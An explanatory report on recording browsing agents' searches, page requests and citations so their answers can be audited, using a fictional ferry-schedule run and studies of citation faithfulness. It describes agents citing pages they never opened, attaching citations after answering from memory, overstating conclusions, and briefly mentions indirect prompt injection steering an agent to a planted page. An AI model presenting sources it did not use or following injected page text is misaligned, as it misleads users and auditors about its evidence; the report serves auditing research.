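# Logging the pages and links an AI agent visited so that its answers can be audited

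## How a browsing agent gets from a question to an answer

A browsing agent is a language model connected to software that can search the web and load pages. When someone asks it a question, it runs searches, opens some of the results, follows links and writes an answer with a list of citations. Everything it does on the web between receiving the question and giving the answer is one browsing run. The person who asked usually sees only the question and the answer. If anyone keeps a record of the searches that found nothing, the pages the agent read but did not use, and the requests that failed, it is the agent's operator.

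A navigation log lists, in order, the searches an agent ran, the pages it requested and the links it followed between receiving a question and giving an answer. An execution trace also includes the model's own messages and the inputs and outputs of each tool, so it can hold the text of a page where the navigation log has only the address. Many of the people who could use these records are external auditors, meaning anyone who checks a run without operating the agent, such as a user who doubts the answer, an evaluator, an investigator or a regulator.

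Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that an auditor cannot tell from a correct answer alone which evidence supported its claims, or whether the agent had good reason for the steps it took. An agent can trust an unreliable page that happens to be right on one point, and may later give a wrong answer to a similar question by relying on the same page.

### The loop

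A language model cannot reach the web by itself. It produces text, some of which is a request in a fixed format to search for certain words or open an address. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again.

The model normally starts with a search query. The harness returns a list of addresses and titles with short extracts, which may be enough to answer a simple question. Otherwise the model requests a whole page. OpenAI labels each action of its search tool for developers as a search, the opening of a page, or a search for text within a page. Following a link means opening a page whose address comes from the page the agent has just read.

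Some providers limit where an address may come from. According to *Web fetch tool*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the agent can open an address only if it has already appeared in a user message, an earlier search result or fetched page, or the output of one of the developer's own tools. This is a security measure, because an agent that could make up addresses could send private data out inside one. The rule also helps auditors, who can use a complete record to trace any page the agent opened back to the search or message that introduced it.

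Next the agent has to condense what it found, because a model can take in only so much text at once. This limit is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. OpenAI caps the working text of its web search at 128,000 tokens, so a single long paper could nearly fill it. Harnesses therefore cut pages short or filter them. In the newer versions of the tool covered by Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model writes a small program that picks out the relevant parts of the search results, and only those parts reach the model. The text the model read can therefore differ from the page the harness received, so a record of the page doesn't show an auditor what the model read.

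The agent may then gather more material. Anthropic says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison or a question about many things can take ten or more. When the model stops retrieving material, or reaches a limit the developer has set, it writes the answer and cites a selection of the sources it retrieved. OpenAI offers developers a separate list of every address the search retrieved, which it says is often longer than the list of citations.

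### WebGPT, an early agent with an open path

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT, an early browsing agent, at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3, a language model of the time, to answer questions using a text-only browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. WebGPT is a useful example because its whole mechanism is documented and its way of collecting evidence was unusually strict.

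At each step the model received a written summary: the question, the text around the cursor on the current page, and a digest of its past actions. It had to reply with one command: search, click a numbered link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The harness executed the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. Searches went to Microsoft's Bing. When the model clicked a link, a script fetched the page directly and reduced it to text. If the fetch failed or timed out, the model received an error message instead.

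The quote command was the most useful one for later checking. The model named a passage, and the harness searched for it in the current page, ignoring differences of case and spacing. The harness stored the extract, with the page's title and domain name, only if it found the passage, so the model could not make up a quotation. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop, or when it reached a limit on the number of actions or on the total length of the quotes. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the stored quotes. Those quotes were the only text from the web available to it at that step, so anything else in the answer had to come from its training.

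Nakano and colleagues listed transparency as a benefit because a person could inspect the entire browsing process, but they also acknowledged a weakness. The human raters who judged WebGPT's answers were told to check whether the references supported the claims, without doing their own research. This rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if they were not a fair sample of the evidence. A reader who has only the quotes cannot detect this selective citation. Any evidence of it would be in the pages that the agent opened but did not quote.

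The harness removed search results from Reddit and Quora so that the model would not copy answers from there. It also returned an error message in place of any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question. Both precautions were sensible in an experiment, but they affected what the model found. Because the harness applied them, a log of only the model's requests would not record them.

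### Who does what in current agents

Current research agents still run the same loop, but with more components around it. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: planning, where the agent breaks the question into smaller goals; question developing, where it turns each goal into search queries and revises them based on what it has found; web exploration; and report writing. The paper contrasts this with older systems that fetched a batch of documents once and had the model write from them.

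WebGPT's strict limit on the evidence an answer could use has mostly disappeared. In the basic form of Anthropic's search tool, every search result goes into the model's context, and the answer can draw on any of it. The citations therefore no longer list everything that was available to the model when it wrote the answer.

Some of the harness has also moved from the developer's machines to the provider's. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates tools by where their code runs. A client tool runs in the developer's own application. The model issues a request, the developer's code fetches the page and returns the result, and the developer can log each step first-hand. A server tool, such as web search, runs on the provider's machines. Anthropic explains that the provider runs the operation and feeds the output back to the model before the developer gets a response. The developer usually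 receives a finished run that includes blocks listing what ran and what came back. Only the provider observed every step, so the developer's log is a copy of the provider's account.

Larger systems split one run among several models. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent analyses the question, makes a plan and starts sub-agents, each with its own task and its own working text. The sub-agents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more, then writes the report. A separate citation agent then reads the documents and the report to find where citations belong. Anthropic's instructions allowed one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. A direct comparison could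 therefore leave 20 to 60 entries in the log, spread over several agents.

That division of labour makes the path harder to reconstruct from the answer. The lead agent writes from its sub-agents' summaries of pages, and another component adds the citations at the end. If a sub-agent misreads a page, the lead agent receives the mistake as a finding. A usable log has to cover each sub-agent's requests and the hand-offs between agents.

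Users complained that Anthropic's agents were missing obvious information, and the company's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools. They could diagnose the failures systematically only after adding full tracing to the live system. Asking the question again would not have been a substitute, because the agents take different routes from one run to the next even with identical instructions, so the route of a particular run can be recovered only from a record made at the time.

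Outsiders seldom get a record of the pages and links an agent visited. The best count covers a related kind of agent, "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and draft papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of the 24 systems it examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Those are research projects with a tradition of sharing, so there is no reason to expect the developers of commercial browsing agents to release more.

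### Stored copies and live pages

A log entry such as "opened the operator's timetable" doesn't show which version of the timetable the agent got. The harness or the provider may have fetched the page live from the website, or the text may have come from a search index or cache, which holds copies fetched earlier.

Providers mix live and stored pages. OpenAI's search tool uses live access unless the developer turns it off, in which case the agent sees only stored results. OpenAI's *Web search*, the guide to its separate interface for building agents, describes the same choice between "live" and "cached" modes. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that tries an internal index first and fetches the page live only if the index does not have it. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns developers that the index may be out of date. Anthropic's fetch tool returns a retrieval time with each page, but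 it also caches pages, and Anthropic cautions that the content may not be the latest version.

Reading a stored copy of a page instead of the live one can change the answer to a question about a timetable, because a copy from October may list sailings that the operator cancelled in November. It makes little difference for a question about ancient history. Reading a stored copy also sends no new request to the website, so an auditor cannot use the site's visitor records to confirm that the agent consulted the page.

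### The Northport ferry

From here on, this report uses a small fictional example. Someone asks an agent, "Is the Northport ferry running this winter?" The run has five events, e1 to e5, and involves four pages, P1 to P4.

| Event | What the agent does | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | Searches for the ferry's winter service | Extracts from P1 (the operator's timetable), P2 (a newspaper) and P3 (a travel blog) |
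| e2 | Opens P3 | The blog post |
| e3 | Follows a link in P3 to P4 | A notice page of unknown authorship |
| e4 | Requests P1 | Nothing: the request times out |
| e5 | Answers "suspended until March", citing P1 and P4 | – |

The short answer cites two sources, one of them the ferry company itself, but the log shows that it is less well supported than it looks. The agent never managed to open P1, and all it had from the company was the extract in e1. It reached P4 through a travel blog that the answer doesn't mention, and it never opened the newspaper. The answer doesn't tell the reader about P3 or the failed request.

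All of these steps are plausible. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower. Developers can also miss a failure like e4. When Anthropic's fetch tool cannot load a page, the interface still returns the status code for success and puts the error inside the body of the response, so a developer who logged only status codes would record e4 as a successful read.

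The answer may still be true. Perhaps the ferry is suspended until March, and P4 is a notice that the harbour office forgot to sign. To decide how far to rely on the answer, an external auditor has to settle three questions, each of which needs different evidence.

Is the record true and complete? Somebody could have deleted e4 afterwards, or the harness may never have written it down.

Even a perfect log of the agent's route does not show whether the pages support its claims. That depends on the text of P4 and the extract from P1. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they observe that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

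Something may have diverted the agent to the anonymous notice, which it reached through a link in a travel blog. The blogger may have added the link in good faith, somebody may have put up a false notice for agents to find, or P3 may have contained text instructing the agent to go there, a technique that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

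## Retrieved, opened, cited and used pages

Someone checking an agent's answer usually wants to know its sources, which could mean any of four sets of pages. Retrieved pages appeared in search results returned to the agent. Opened pages are those whose content the agent requested and received. Cited pages are named in the answer. Used pages are those whose content changed the answer.

The log and the answer together fill in three of these sets for the Northport ferry.

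| Page | Retrieved | Opened | Cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1, operator's timetable | yes | no | yes |
| P2, newspaper | yes | no | no |
| P3, travel blog | yes | yes | no |
| P4, anonymous notice | no | yes | yes |

The retrieved set is {P1, P2, P3}, the opened set is {P3, P4} and the cited set is {P1, P4}. None of these sets contains another, because each lacks a page that is in both of the others. No search returned P4, and the agent did not open P1 or cite P3.

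The used set has no column because the log doesn't show which pages influenced the answer. This set may differ from the retrieved, opened and cited sets. The short extract from P1 in the search results could have changed the answer even though the agent never opened P1, and P3 could have changed it without being mentioned.

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records nearly the same three observable sets for agents that check biomedical claims: documents retrieved, documents read and sentences cited. Its harness, unlike the ferry agent's, accepts a citation only if the agent has read the document containing the sentence, so the agent has read every document it cites.

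### How often agents open what they cite

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) counted how many cited links the agents had opened. The paper is mainly about smoothing, in which a report states a conclusion more firmly or more broadly than its sources allow. They tested seven systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu. The 125 questions, drawn from four datasets, all required synthesizing many documents.

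They merged different addresses for the same paper, counted each cited link once per dataset, and checked whether the system had opened it during the run.

| System | ResearcherBench (opened / cited) | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% (95 / 496) | 13.3% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% (169 / 611) | 30.0% | 16.1% | 28.2% |
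| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 / 1,458) | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 / 1,277) | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 / 294) | 64.9% | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 / 1,082) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not measurable | not measurable | not measurable | not measurable |

Only QUEST opened most of the pages it cited, and it did so on only two of the datasets. Luna opened none of the cited pages for 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, and Sonnet 5 opened none for 44 of its 65. Gemini's interface returned only the report and its links, so the pages Gemini opened could not be counted.

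The numbers are less comparable than they look in the table, because the researchers had to define "opened" differently for each kind of record. For Luna and Sol, they looked for a header that marks opened content in the returned search results. OpenAI's tool also reports its actions, but many opened pages come back inside the results of other calls, so counting only the reported actions would have missed about three quarters of the opened pages. For the Claude models, they counted a link as opened if the agent successfully fetched the full page, and for QUEST, if the agent issued a visit. Taken literally, the QUEST rule would count the timed-out request e4 as an opening of P1, but the Claude rule would not.

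A model with a low rate may still have read some of a page's text in its search results. Claude's search results include encrypted page content, so the researchers could not see how much of each page Claude received from the search alone. They could see Luna's search extracts, which were all Luna had for most of its citations and had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words.

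QUEST had the highest rate of opening pages, but it never received a raw page. When it visits a page, a separate model, GPT-5-mini, reads the page and returns evidence and a short summary, both selected to suit the goal QUEST stated for the visit.

### What changed when agents got the full documents

To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues used a model to pick out each report's main conclusions. One model-based agent then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model, GPT-5, weighed both kinds of evidence and scored each conclusion from 1 to 5. A conclusion that can stand as written gets 1, one missing an important qualification gets 3, and one whose central point needs replacing gets 5.

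Two people independently scored 73 of the claims. The judge came within one point of the first annotator on 93% of them and matched exactly on 56%, about as often as the two people matched each other. The judge spread the systems further apart than the annotator did, putting Gemini 1.33 points above Luna compared with the annotator's 0.75. The ranking of the systems is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

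Average scores on ResearcherBench ranged from 1.93 for Sol to 3.27 for Gemini. How often an agent opened the pages it cited was a poor predictor of its score. QUEST opened 74% of its cited links and averaged 2.50, while Sonnet 5 opened 2% and averaged 2.52.

The experiment on access to documents is more informative. The researchers turned off web search, gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents cited in their original reports on 61 ResearcherBench questions, and had them write the reports again. Separately, they added instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources and avoid conclusive language the sources did not warrant.

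| Condition | Luna: mean score | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: mean score | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original web search | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Full documents | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

Giving the model the full text of the cited documents helped a little, and it helped much more when the model was also instructed to respect that text. One report on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks originally claimed that protection of old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The judge gave that claim a 4 because the cited documents included evidence that hard freezing works. With both the documents and the instructions, the model listed freezing among the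 workable methods and scored 1.

This shows that an agent citing a page it hasn't opened can leave out qualifications it could have found by opening the page. It doesn't show that an agent would write better reports if it chose to open more pages, because the researchers made that choice here.

The smoothing score compares claims only with cited documents, so an audit that relies on it can miss uncited sources. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search queries, results and cited addresses. The search results supported most claims in answers that used search, but for a "non-trivial fraction" of claims, the support was in results that the answer did not cite.

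A match between a claim and an uncited page does not prove that the model used the page, because the claim may have come from its training data.

### What it takes for a page to be used

An agent used a page if its answer would have been different without it. The direct test is to rerun the agent with the page removed or altered and see whether the answer changes. This is a replay, a new run from a recorded point with the same or deliberately changed page content.

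The effect of removing a page depends on the point in the log at which the auditor removes it. If the auditor removes P3, the travel blog, before the agent opens it at e2, the agent never finds the link to P4, and the answer probably changes. If the auditor lets the agent reach P4 and removes only the blog's text before the final step, the answer may well stay the same. P3 led the agent to P4 but may not have affected the writing of the answer at all, so an auditor has to say which kind of use is in question.

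Removing one page at a time can also miss a page's contribution. If the agent had opened the newspaper and found the same suspension reported there, removing either the newspaper or the notice would not change the answer. Neither page would count as used, although the agent needed at least one of them.

No amount of logging replaces the test, because two runs can leave the same log but use the pages differently. Suppose two runs have the same five events, answer and two citations. In run A, the model has no information about this winter until it reads P4, where it finds "suspended until March". In run B, the model composes "suspended until March" as soon as it receives the question, because its training data covered a suspension in an earlier winter. It then looks through the pages for something to cite and chooses P1 and P4.

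The two navigation logs are identical. If we change P4 to announce a return to service in January and replay both runs from e3, the answer changes in run A but not in run B, so only run A used P4. The citation is correct in both runs because the original P4 reports the suspension, but run B would have given the same answer in a winter when the ferry was sailing.

### Tests for citations attached afterwards

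Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the pattern in run B post-rationalization. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents fetched for the question.) They consider a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful.

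They looked for such citations in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered a question using five documents. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, typically two to four tokens, into a document it had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the end of a document adds no evidence, so the model should not cite the document because of it. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had marked as relevant but not cited.

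The paper's headline figure of 57% comes from one model and one kind of planting. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the Ledger article was still available to it.

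Planting words in a retrieved but uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI. All three datasets draw on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which draws on the wider web, the citation moved for 2.9% of claims.

In another version of the test, the raw numbers can be badly misleading without the control. The researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence, and the model cited those passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without any planting it cited all of them, because the researchers had selected only passages that were already cited.

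But the control cannot explain the fall from 57% to 14%, because the rate without planting is zero by construction for a passage the model had left uncited. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. As a share of all answers, their 57% would still be at least 36%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the different model, prompt and way of choosing the words, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for a current commercial agent.

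Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages.

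All these tests examine how the model picks a citation, not how it reached the answer. The model may well have read the Ledger article, answered from it, and then attached the wrong citation. One in seven is the rate at which a few stray words can change a citation, and the share of answers composed from memory could be higher or lower.

### Removing documents one at a time

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, go after use more directly. Their system keeps separate records of which documents it retrieved, which the answer cited and which influenced the answer. It estimates influence by deleting one document from the model's input, generating the answer again and scoring the difference:

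influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

Each change is scored from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Each document then gets one of four labels, based on its influence score and whether the answer cites it. A cited document is "used" if its score reaches a threshold and a "hallucinated citation" if it doesn't. An uncited document is "uncited influential" if its score reaches the threshold and "low influence" if it doesn't.

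In the worked example, the model was asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, so an ordinary citation check would pass the answer. After deleting each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, the system labelled one citation as used and the other as hallucinated. It also labelled seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

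That result is weaker than the labels suggest. The set-up allowed at most two citations, so at least eight of the ten documents had to go uncited whatever their influence. The threshold for counting a document as influential is normally the median score for the question, so about half the documents pass it even if all of them matter equally. In this example the mean influence was 0.97 on a scale up to 1. If that is the average over the ten documents, even the "hallucinated" citation must have scored about 0.65 or more. Deleting almost any document made the small, three-billion-parameter model rewrite its answer in largely different words, and the score does not distinguish a change in wording from a change in meaning.

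The measure can also miss real influence. Faizan and Alharthi point out that deleting a document might lower the probability of the model's preferred word from 0.9 to 0.6. That word would still be the most likely, so the printed answer would be identical. Measuring the shift requires the model's probabilities, which their software did not expose.

The study also did not measure how often citation and influence differ. The full evaluation covered 7,405 questions, but the researchers turned off influence testing because it would have taken about eleven model runs per question. Keeping separate records is a sound design, but the evidence that citation and influence differ in this system comes from only one question.

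### Telling influence from ordinary variation

Agents vary between identical runs, so a changed answer after a deletion may have nothing to do with the deletion. Yi and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They wanted to know whether an agent would read and cite different things when graphics processor errors silently corrupted its search scores.

They saved the search scores from a correct computation and from a faulty one, then gave them to the same agent on healthy hardware. Each comparison had at least four runs: two with the correct scores, one with the corrupted scores, and one with the corrupted scores replaced by the correct ones. The two correct runs show how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. The restored run shows whether undoing the corruption brings back the original evidence.

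The agents, built on the small models Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B IT, had to decide whether the scientific literature supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The researchers chose 27 pairs of a corrupted score file and a claim for which the corruption had changed the top ten search results, and repeated all of them in eight batches. For seven pairs, the corruption changed the citations in every batch, and for four of those it also changed which documents the agent read. The verdict stayed the same throughout, and the correct scores restored the original evidence.

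In one of these cases, the claim was that reactive oxygen species activate a protein called FoxO3a in dying neurons. With correct scores, Gemma cited a sentence about these molecules and autophagy, in which cells break down their own parts. With corrupted scores, it cited a sentence about how they help cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim about FoxO3a, but both runs returned the correct verdict, "supported". An auditor who compared only the verdicts would have found no errors and no difference between the runs.

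The seven combinations cover only two claims, and the researchers had picked cases where a change was likely. In a separate series that they did not select this way, the cited sentences differed between corrupted and correct scores in 5 of 382 comparisons, and between two runs with the same correct scores in 8. Without the repeated correct run, the 5 differences would have looked like an effect of the corruption.

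The agents depended on having text to read. When the researchers blanked out titles and abstracts, leaving only document numbers and scores, Qwen's verdict changed in 57 of 81 comparisons and Gemma's in 28 of 40.

### Influence without support

Gemma's two citations could not justify its verdict, whatever part they played in producing it. Wang and colleagues base their account of agent records on this difference between producing an answer and justifying it. They use "execution provenance" for the whole graph of a run, which shows what the agent did, what each step produced and what affected what. "Evidence tracing" is a narrower view of the same graph, limited to the links that bear on whether content supports or contradicts a claim.

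Each kind of link between a page and an answer needs its own proof. The log can prove that the agent requested the page. Proving that the page supports the answer requires comparing the two texts, and proving that the answer depended on the page requires a replay or some other intervention. Wang and colleagues call a citation a "declared" link, meaning one that the agent itself reports, and rank it as the weakest kind.

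In the ferry run, the travel blog influenced the answer by leading the agent to P4, even if it contains nothing about this winter's service and so doesn't support the answer. The newspaper's third paragraph might support the answer by confirming the suspension, but the agent saw only an extract, which may not have influenced the answer.

A page can supply the words of a claim without supporting it. Suppose P4 reads "suspended until further notice, next update in March", and the agent writes "suspended until March". The agent opened, cited and used P4, and a replay without P4 would confirm that the answer depended on it. But the agent mistook the date of the next update for the end of the suspension, and an auditor can discover that only by reading P4.

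## What providers disclose of the path, and why they withhold the rest

An outsider can audit a browsing run only from what the provider discloses. A developer who builds on a provider's interface receives a structured response that software can save, while someone using the finished application sees whatever the developer displays. The table compares what each of them sees, based on the providers' 2026 documentation and a few outside tests.

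| Part of the run | OpenAI web search | Anthropic web search | Anthropic web fetch | Google grounded search | Ordinary user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search queries | Usually | Yes | Runs no searches | Yes | In applications grounded in Google Search |
| Addresses of search results | Full list, on request | Yes | Runs no searches | Supporting pages only, often as redirects | Cited pages only |
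| Pages opened | In part | Opens no pages | Yes, with the time | No | At most in a live list of steps |
| Page text | Extracts and some opened text, largely undocumented | Encrypted, apart from short quotations | Full text | No | No |
| Failed requests | Status "failed" | Error code | Error code | No | Rarely |
| Sub-agent activity | None described | None described | None described | No | Rarely |

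### OpenAI's actions and sources

OpenAI's tool returns an item for each call, showing the action the model took. According to OpenAI, a search action "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. If the model opened a page, the item can include the page's address, and if it searched within a page, the item can include the words it looked for. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can open pages or search within them.

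OpenAI returns the full list of retrieved addresses only if the developer asks for it in the request. It describes the list both as the addresses retrieved during a search and as those the model "consulted" for its response, but the two may differ. In the ferry run, the list would include the newspaper, although the agent never opened it. Sports, weather and financial data come from live feeds, which OpenAI lists under labels such as "oai-weather" instead of addresses, so an auditor learns the kind of source but has no page to check.

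OpenAI's guide explains how to obtain raw results only in its section on image search. Yet Singha Roy and colleagues obtained text extracts and some opened pages from OpenAI's models, so the interface can return more text than the guide describes. Auditors have no assurance that OpenAI will keep returning this text.

Providers disclose less about failures. The documentation for ExOpenAI, a library for calling OpenAI's interface from the programming language Elixir, lists "failed" as one of four possible statuses for a search call. That status alone would show that e4, the ferry agent's request for the timetable, failed, but not whether the page timed out or had moved.

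Developers who use OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface get only the answer and its cited addresses, because that interface doesn't support complete source lists. Two applications that both use OpenAI's search could therefore leave very different records.

### Anthropic's encrypted search results

Anthropic returns a fuller list of events but hides most of the search result text. Its documentation gives the example of a question about when Claude Shannon was born. The response contains the query, the address and title of a Wikipedia page, the date the page was last updated, and the result's content as an encrypted string.

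The developer cannot read this encrypted string but must send it back unchanged to continue the conversation. Anthropic then decrypts it and puts the search result back into the model's context. If the string is missing or altered, the request fails. The only page text the developer can read is the quotation attached to each citation, which is at most 150 characters (about 25 words).

In Anthropic's record, a failed search returns an error code, while a search without matches returns an empty list. If the ferry agent had searched for a suspension notice, an empty list would be weak evidence that the ferry was running, but an error code would be no evidence either way.

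Anthropic discloses much more through the fetch tool, which returns the address, full text and retrieval time of each page, and an encoded copy of the file if it is a PDF. The tool has separate error codes for pages that would not load, addresses blocked by the developer's rules, and unsupported file types. The developer of the ferry agent would probably see the code "url_not_accessible" at e4.

An independent tester's *Platform Comparisons* rates this tool's visibility as high because it is the only platform compared whose response includes the raw result. The tester also found that the tool often gets little or no prose from pages that depend heavily on styling or scripts. The raw result lets a developer see that the agent opened a page but received almost nothing, whereas a log containing only the address would make the visit look like a normal read.

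Newer versions let developers remove some of this record. When the model has filtered its search results with a program, the developer can set the interface to omit those searches and their results from the response. The default is to keep everything, and Anthropic offers the option for automated workflows that don't need the raw content. Anthropic says the newer fetch tool has a similar option. Searches may therefore be missing from a developer's log because of a setting the developer chose.

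### Google's supporting links

Google uses the term "grounding" for basing an answer on retrieved sources. The fields listed in Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* include the search queries, the web pages that support the answer, and links between passages of the answer and those pages. The metadata gives each page's address, title and domain name. It has no field for page text, pages opened or failed requests.

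Google's older models also gave a score from 0 to 1 for how confident the system was that a page supported a passage. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of scores is empty. Some answers come without any of these records. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* gives low source relevance and incomplete information in the response as possible reasons.

The addresses a provider returns can make later checking harder. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that the interface returned redirect addresses on a Google server instead of the original ones, and that the title field held only a domain name. The developer wanted the original addresses in order to test links, write full citations, remove duplicates and archive the sources.

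Google's documentation partly supports this. In its sample answer about the weather in Chicago, the title and domain of one source are both "weatherbug.com", and Google says it returns redirect addresses for image results. Google neither gives an expiry date for these links nor promises that they will last. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by following each redirect during the run and saving the address it leads to. If the redirect to P4 later stopped working, a log without the destination address would identify only the website that carried the anonymous notice.

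Gemini Deep Research discloses even less: it gave Singha Roy and colleagues only a report and its links. A developer who submitted the ferry question to it would know no more about the agent's path than the person who asked.

### Open agents

By contrast, outsiders can control the harness of DR Tulu and QUEST, the two open research agents in the same study. Researchers can run these agents themselves, so every query and page request passes through software they can inspect and change. They can save each request before it is sent and each result as it comes back, including results the agent later ignores.

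The researchers still can't inspect every component. A search company may choose the results by a method they cannot see, and QUEST reads pages through another company's model, GPT-5-mini. But the researchers can save both the page text sent to that model and the summary it returns, then compare them to check whether the summary dropped a qualification. With a hosted agent, they would need the provider to return both texts.

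Researchers who control the harness can record a full trace, but it helps later auditors only if the researchers save and share it.

### What appears on the screen

Providers require developers to show users some of the path. OpenAI requires prominent, clickable citations wherever an application displays web results, and Anthropic requires developers who show its output directly to users to cite the original source.

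Google goes further and makes developers display the search queries as "Search Suggestions". Developers may not alter these, and should keep them visible as long as the answer is. Tapping one opens Google's results for that query. Seeing the queries helps a reader judge whether the agent searched for something sensible, but Google produces the results at the time of the tap, so they may differ from what the agent received.

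Many research products also show a running list of steps while the agent works. In January 2026, a columnist for the Japanese technology site @IT wrote that these steps flash past too quickly to follow and leave almost nothing a user can retrieve or reuse afterwards. The columnist also could not tell whether a displayed step matched what the system was doing, and pointed out that many commercial services write these steps as explanations and don't expose the model's raw reasoning. This is one user's experience and not a test across products, but it shows how a display differs from a record. For example, the step "checking the ferry timetable" would look the same whether the page loaded or timed out.

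In August 2026, Google was testing a more lasting display, a Gemini tab in Chrome's history page, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab*. The tab was meant to log what the assistant did in the browser, such as downloading files and filling in passwords. Users have good reason to review these actions, which can affect their accounts and devices. A tab that listed only these actions would not help someone check an answer, because that depends more on knowing which pages the assistant read.

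### Search licences

None of these documents gives a general reason for withholding the path. Several explanations are plausible, and providers' statements partly support some of them, but they mostly concern page text or the model's reasoning. They are weak reasons for withholding page addresses.

Providers may withhold the text because they lack the right to pass it on. A provider that buys search results from another company may have agreed to use the text only inside its own system, and publishers may object to an interface that redistributes their pages. This explanation is an inference from how the interfaces behave, since none of the providers' documents covered here gives it as a reason.

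Licensing restrictions explain this behaviour fairly well. Anthropic encrypts text from search results but returns the full text of pages that its fetch tool loads. If it wanted to keep page text from developers, it would have to hide both. Google's format similarly includes a text field for documents retrieved from a customer's own collection or a public dataset, but none for ordinary web pages. Google runs its own search engine, so the obstacle there is probably publishers' rights rather than a licence from another search company.

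A licence could justify withholding the text of P2, the newspaper, while still allowing the provider to name it. OpenAI and Anthropic both return the addresses of search results, including those the answer doesn't cite. The published display terms also favour disclosure, since all three companies require developers to show links to sources. Private contracts may have stricter terms, but a provider that relies on them could say so without publishing the contract.

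### Rivals training on the record

A detailed trace pairs each situation the agent faced with the step it took next, so a competitor could use it to train a cheaper model to imitate those steps. This concern is realistic, since Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT to browse partly on recordings of people doing the same task.

When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning. That decision did not cover the pages a model visits, so outsiders are inferring when they apply the same motive to navigation logs.

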